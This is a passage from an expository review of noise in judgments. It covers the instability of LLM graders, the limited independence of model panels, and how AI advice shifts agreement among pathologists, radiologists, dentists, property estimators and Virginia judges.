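At temperature zero, the flip rates fell to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. On average, a majority vote of 11 runs at temperature 1 had a 95 percent chance of matching the 50-run majority. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs were not enough.

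Spelling mistakes and slang in a text can push verdicts in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, four models read passages about two people and decided whether each passage named one of them as the answer to a loaded question, such as "Who lacked the stamina?", or left it open. Llama was the least stable, and Google's Gemma was the most stable, changing fewer than 2 percent of its verdicts at realistic levels of misspelling and slang. In the worst case, changes from neutral to biased outnumbered changes the other way by 120 to 1. Changes this lopsided don't cancel out over many texts, so they would raise the measured bias in a collection of forum posts, for example.

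A variance table also depends on how the researcher measures the answers. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) collected 12,933 answers about 20 brands from three AI services in eight languages and used a separate program to score their sentiment. The language of the question accounted for 26.5 percent of the variance and the brand for 1.5 percent. Without the English answers, language's share fell to 5.1 percent. The program rated 36 percent of the English answers negative, compared with 0.7 percent of the others, and English was the only one of the eight languages in its documented sentiment training. The English answers may really have been more negative, or the program may have missed negative statements in the other languages.

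The remaining 69 percent of the variance in Żatuchin's full analysis mixes repeat-to-repeat variation with every interaction between brand, language, service and question, so it is not a measure of occasion noise either. An earlier version of the paper used the data to recommend how to divide a budget among repeats, prompts and languages, but Żatuchin has withdrawn that advice.

### Panels of graders

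Most of the noise in the essay marks comes from differences between models, so an obvious remedy is to put each case to several models, in several wordings, and average the answers. Repeating the same question averages out chance variation, changing the wording averages out reactions to phrasing, and using different models averages out their differences in severity and their individual quirks. The spread of the answers can also show which cases need a person's attention.

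Boustanifar and Mansouri found that averaging seven models' scores made the ranking of companies' calls reliable, by a conventional threshold, for ten of the thirteen measures. The scores themselves were reliable for only five, because they still depended on which models were on the panel.

Shared errors set a limit to what a panel can do. If *n* graders have errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, the variance of their average error is

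σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent errors this would be σ²/n, so the panel is worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. However many graders join, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation ρ among nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was .39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2, independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. New wordings and a higher temperature barely changed the effective number of independent models, and step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced it.

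On two further sets of questions, the best single model clearly beat the panel, but identifying the best model requires some trusted answers to check against. People disagree on many of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. But the result was similar, at 2.0 effective votes, on a test with more definite answers.

Newer models make fewer errors but seem to share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of .56, and the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time,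 compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so independence is of limited use when the independent graders are much worse.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain a good part of the .56, just as unusual human votes could in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. If three models each erred independently on 4 percent of questions, and 4 percent of the key were wrong, their recorded errors would correlate at about .46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random mistakes in the key and found it small, but they report this for the weaker models, whose many real errors would hide it. Nobody has shown that the key is that bad, so the finding is still evidence of shared errors, though the exact number is somewhat uncertain.

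Using a different kind of system does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a system that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev was most confidently wrong, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. On six of seven sets of graded work, Jev and all the language models also gave lower scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria never stated. Such conventions could also explain some of the 88-point offset in the Brazilian essays. If so, anchor essays would help where adding more models would not.

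A panel can also include people. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared two human raters with seven older models on 120 essays by learners of Chinese. The people were more reliable than the models, and combining both sets of scores improved reliability further.

People may also notice a legitimate disagreement that a panel of models doesn't show. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The official rules don't specify how to mark a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored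 in or near the majority's range, and none consistently gave marks as low as the third examiner's. This count comes from three answers to one question, so the models may not agree with the majority elsewhere. But an exam board that consulted only the models would have had little reason to suspect a gap in its rules.

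## Pathologists, appraisers and courts with AI advice

People who consult an AI often keep the final say, so the effect of the advice on noise depends on how much weight each person gives it. Suppose a person's own estimate is *x*, the advice is *a*, and the person gives the advice a weight *w* between 0 (ignoring it) and 1 (copying it). The final estimate is

(1 − w)x + wa

If everyone gets the same advice and gives it the same weight w, the spread of their estimates shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size. With a weight of 0.4, a spread of 100 becomes 60. Each estimate also includes 40 percent of the advice's error, so advice that is 50 too high makes every estimate 20 higher than correct advice would.

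In practice, some people trust advice more than others. If the weights differ, and have nothing to do with people's own estimates, the variance of the final estimates is

E[(1 − w)²]σ² + Var(w)(a − μ)²

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of the unaided estimates, E is an average over people, and Var(w) is the variance of their weights. The first term is what remains of the original disagreement. The second is new disagreement between people who follow the advice and people who don't, and it grows as the advice gets further from what people already thought.

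Advice can therefore add noise. Suppose people's judgments have a standard deviation (σ) of 100 and the advice is 200 away from their mean. If half the people copy the advice and half ignore it, the standard deviation rises to √(0.5 × 100² + 0.25 × 200²), or about 122.

Advice that adds noise can still reduce error. If the advice in this example is exactly right, people's typical error falls from 224 to 158, because the advice removes more bias than it adds noise. If the unaided average was right, the typical error rises from 100 to 158. The spread with advice is 122 in both cases, so a noise audit couldn't distinguish them.

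Advice that varies between users adds a third term, E[w²]τ², where τ is the spread of the advice. That term could be large for language models, since their grades for the Brazilian essays had a spread of about 98 points across models and runs.

### House prices and two kinds of help

An experiment on property prices shows how unequal the weights can be. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 laypeople to estimate the prices of the same 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. One group reviewed them without help, while another saw a price predicted by a statistical model trained on real listings.

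In two more groups, a program asked each person to look again at 15 pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from the predicted majority view. Only one of these groups was told that their rankings differed from that view. The table shows how much closer people came to the average estimate and to the true price.

| Help during the review | Average move towards the mean estimate | Average fall in error |
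|---|---|---|
| None | $2,271 (not significant) | $7,564 (not significant) |
| Predicted price | $122,188 | $104,863 |
| Chosen pairs, without the reason | $26,486 | $33,132 |
| Chosen pairs, with the reason | $26,314 | $28,054 |

A further group reviewed random pairs, which made no significant difference to either measure.

People who saw a predicted price left 33 percent of their estimates unchanged and moved 65 percent of them towards the prediction. They copied it exactly in 47 percent of those moves, or about 31 percent of all estimates. So roughly a third of the weights on the advice were 0, a third were 1, and a third were in between. If the in-between group moved half the distance, the formula implies that advice would add noise only when it was more than about 1.9 standard deviations from people's average. The predictions were fairly accurate, so probably few were that far away.

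In a pilot study on predicting crime, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave people advice that was right only 58 percent of the time. The advice had no significant overall effect on how consistent their answers were, because it raised consistency on some cases and lowered it on others. Consistency typically fell on cases where people had started out right and the advice drew some of them away from the right answer.

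The predicted prices and the chosen pairs may also reduce different kinds of noise. Level noise, such as one person pricing every apartment 20 percent too high, doesn't affect agreement on rankings. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on rankings rose by about .12 with predicted prices and by .15 to .16 with the chosen pairs, although the pairs improved agreement in dollars far less than the predicted prices did. The pairs probably reduced mainly pattern and occasion noise, while the predicted prices also gave everyone a common price level.

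Choosing pairs requires only data on how people compare apartments, not true prices, so an organisation could use the method where there is no agreed right answer. But the method pulls people towards the majority, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that this can silence minority views.

### Pathologists and missed carcinomas

The most detailed evidence on professionals comes from *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025). Eight pathologists from French hospitals graded 115 slides of throat tissue as normal, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (precancerous changes), or invasive carcinoma. They graded every slide once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart, and the order of the two gradings was random. The AI showed a predicted grade, a confidence score and a map of the areas its prediction was based on.

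The average kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from .616 without AI to .736 with it. Their accuracy, measured by agreement with the grades of two outside experts, also improved. Their kappas with the experts ranged from .576 to .742 without AI and from .698 to .767 with it, so the lowest rose more than the highest. They averaged .73 with AI, while the AI alone scored .675.

The improvement depended on how confident the AI was. Kappa rose from .731 to .809 on its high-confidence slides, but only from .522 to .533 on the others. The pathologists may have sensibly discounted the less confident predictions, or those slides may have been hard for everyone.

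Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also examined whether the pathologists kept their independent judgment. On average, the pathologists disagreed with the AI on 32 percent of slides. In about 30 percent of those disagreements they corrected the AI's mistake, and in the other 70 percent the pathologist's grade was wrong. But they corrected all three slides that the AI had wrongly called carcinoma, two of them with high confidence.

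Missed cancers are the more serious problem. With AI, the pathologists missed the carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings of carcinoma slides. In 19 of those 35, the AI had missed it too. These 19 readings came from six slides, all with low confidence scores. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had recognised the carcinoma when working without AI.

The two less experienced pathologists, one recently qualified and one who didn't specialise in head and neck tissue, seemed to ignore low confidence scores and accepted predictions of normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia. A specialist rejected a low-grade prediction and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was still wrong but less dangerous for the patient. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for doubtful predictions.

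Even so, the AI prevented more missed cancers than it appears to have caused. The pathologists detected 82.7 percent of carcinomas without it and 88.8 percent with it, so they missed a carcinoma in about 54 readings without AI and about 35 with it. The AI also may not have caused all five of the new errors, because pathologists sometimes change their minds without any advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an older study in which pathologists' two assessments of the same biopsy correlated at only .61. A second unaided reading of each slide would have shown how many such reversals to expect.

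### Radiologists and dentists

An adviser can help even if it is less accurate than the people it advises. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, had seven radiologists look for fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with brittle bones, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The AI was right on 74.8 percent of examinations, the radiologists alone on 83.4 percent, and the radiologists with AI on 90.7 percent. Their kappa rose from .52 to .74. Because the AI round always came second, practice may explain part of both gains.

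Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 59 to 36 per radiologist. But the AI missed 80 of the 206 fractures, and the average radiologist's misses rose from 41 to 47. The radiologists apparently took on some of the AI's error, as the weighting model predicts.

Pauling and colleagues compared the AI's output with the seven radiologists' first-round readings, made before they had seen it. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them. Because the radiologists had not yet seen the AI's output, this doesn't show that they overrule bad advice. The changes they made between rounds are better evidence. The average radiologist changed the verdict on 50 images. About 37 of those changes were towards the AI's answer, and 83 percent of them were correct. Of the 13 or so changes away from it, 47 percent were correct.

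Experienced people gained less from AI advice in Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*. Six dental students, six dentists and six dental radiologists checked 369 tooth surfaces for early decay, first alone and later with AI. The AI found only 55 percent of the decay but raised almost no false alarms. With it, the dentists' detection rate fell from 72 to 64 percent and the radiologists' from 78 to 70 percent, but both groups raised fewer false alarms.

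Their judgments had moved towards the tool's, but overall accuracy improved significantly only for the students. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain or loss for the dentists and radiologists. All three groups also became more confident, including when they were wrong.

Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues compared each group with an expert panel, so their main kappas don't measure agreement between observers. But they calculated confidence intervals by resampling the observers, so a wide interval suggests that the observers differed a lot. The interval for the detection rate narrowed from 59–83 percent to 58–68 percent for the dentists, but widened from 73–82 percent to 63–78 percent for the radiologists. This is weak evidence, with six people in each group, but the radiologists' interval would widen if they gave the tool's advice unequal weight, with some following it and missing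 more decay while others carried on as before.

### Agreement by copying

A rise in kappa shows that people agree more often, but not which kind of noise fell, because all three kinds lower kappa. To separate them, researchers need the same person to read the same case several times with AI and several times without. In the three medical studies, each person read each case only once with AI and once without.

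Kappa also reaches 1 if everyone copies the same answer. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (Solass, Desteffani and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists and three medical students scored 50 breast cancers for four proteins that guide treatment, first by eye and four weeks later with software. Some of the paper's authors work for the software's maker. With the software, the two pathologists had a kappa of 1.00 on three of the four proteins, up from .94, .58 and .46.

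One of the three is Ki67, a marker of how fast a tumour is growing, which pathologists score as a percentage of cells. The two pathologists' percentages agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient that rounds to 1.00. Two people estimating by eye would be unlikely to match so closely, so they had probably accepted the software's figure. Solass and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such anchoring.

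Copying the software may be sensible here, since it counts cells that people can only estimate. But if pathologists copy it, their agreement is no evidence that the count is right, and a second opinion from a colleague with the same software adds very little. The software's classification of Ki67 differed from the original hospital report in 11 of the 50 cases, but those reports were also noisy human judgments, so nobody knows which was wrong.

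Cases where the AI is wrong can help show whether its advice makes people better at the task or whether they just copy it. People who have improved should still spot many of the AI's mistakes, whereas people who copy will agree on the wrong answer. An experimenter could also plant some false advice and count how many people follow it.

### Judges who use the same score differently

When advice is optional, judges can give it very uneven weight. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a checklist that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offences. It gave points for age, criminal record, employment and other facts, and recommended a lighter alternative, such as probation instead of jail, for defendants who scored below a cutoff.

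The scores affected sentencing. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But when a lighter alternative was recommended, judges followed the recommendation in only 44 percent of cases.

Much of the judges' resistance to the score concerned age. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 points for having been to jail or prison at least five times. Judges tended to be lenient with young defendants because courts have long considered them less to blame.

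Judges differed in how much the score influenced them, so a low score helped a defendant more in some courts than in others. Unlike leniency that all judges share, this variation can be noise. In the courts where the score had the most influence, Black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants', although Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of such a change statewide. Prosecutors negotiate many of the sentences, so the differences between courts are not all due to judges. Some may also have a practical reason, since research that Stevenson and Doleac cite suggests that judges choose alternatives to jail more often where their county offers them.

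Uneven use of the checklist doesn't prove that sentences became noisier overall, because the checklist may have removed more disagreement than it added. But a state that gives every judge the same score can't assume the score will have the same effect in every court.

### Can noise protect people from biased advice?

If people follow advice less when it is noisy, noise might limit the harm that biased advice does. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, make this argument with a computer simulation. Four simulated officers meet members of the public and decide whether to detain them. An officer starts with a belief *z*, between 0 and 1, that the person is guilty. Advice changes this to

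zᵝ + ε

and the officer detains the person if the result is at least 0.5. Advice with β below 1 is biased towards detention, and advice with β above 1 is biased against it. The random term ε is zero for advice from an algorithm and can be as large as 0.5 in either direction for advice from a human colleague.

An officer with a belief of 0.4 would not detain the person without advice. If β is 0.5 and the algorithm's advice has no noise, the belief rises to √0.4, or about 0.63, and the officer detains the person every time. If the advice is noisy, with all values of ε between −0.5 and 0.5 equally likely, the officer detains the person only 63 percent of the time. Over many encounters, noise brings the number of detentions closer to what neutral advice would have produced.

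But noise would weaken good advice in the same way. The officers' starting beliefs are also random and unrelated to guilt, so the simulation can't show whether relying on those beliefs improves their decisions. Giving biased advice less weight would reduce its influence too, without making the outcome depend on chance.

Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied also found that noisier advice did not make the total number of detentions vary more between runs. They conclude that it may be hard to trace noise in a whole system back to individuals, and question whether noise audits are feasible. But totals are a poor measure of noise. If two officers judge the same two people and each detains a different one, their totals are equal even though they disagree about both people. A noise audit would detect the disagreement because it compares judgments of the same case.

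### When users get different advice

In the medical and house-price experiments, everyone who got a prediction for a case saw the same one, from image-analysis software or a simple statistical model. Few experiments so far seem to report how much people differ from one another after getting advice from a language model. The existing results may not apply there, because a language model's advice can differ between users and can include arguments that change how much weight people give it.

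Some of the variation can come from the user. For example, clients may have to tell an AI financial adviser how much risk they are willing to take. If a client answers "cautious" one week and "balanced" the next, even a perfectly consistent model will recommend two different portfolios. Asking the client the same questions again would reveal this noise, but rerunning the model on the same answers would not.

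Simple checklists have the same weakness. In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in the risk form. Stevenson and Doleac found no signs that officials had nudged scores across the cutoff, but their test would not detect honest differences in how two officials completed the form.

Advice can also make people's errors more alike, which matters when an organisation averages their forecasts. Suppose 100 forecasters make independent errors of typical size σ. Each consults an AI model whose errors are equally large, and gives its forecast a weight of one half. If the errors of the different models correlate at .77, the results are:

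| | One forecaster's typical error | Typical error of the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | σ | 0.10σ |
| Each consults a different model | 0.71σ | 0.44σ |
| All consult the same model | 0.71σ | 0.50σ |

Every forecaster becomes more accurate, but the group's average becomes much less accurate, and using different models hardly helps. The example exaggerates the loss because real forecasters read the same news and already share some errors.

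Researchers could test whether the models' errors spread to people by recording each person's forecast before and after the advice and, once the outcomes are known, comparing how strongly people's errors correlate in the two sets. In this example, the correlation would rise from 0 to about .39 if people used different models and to .50 if they all used the same one. A control group that revised its forecasts without advice would show how much of any rise came from news that everyone had read in the meantime.
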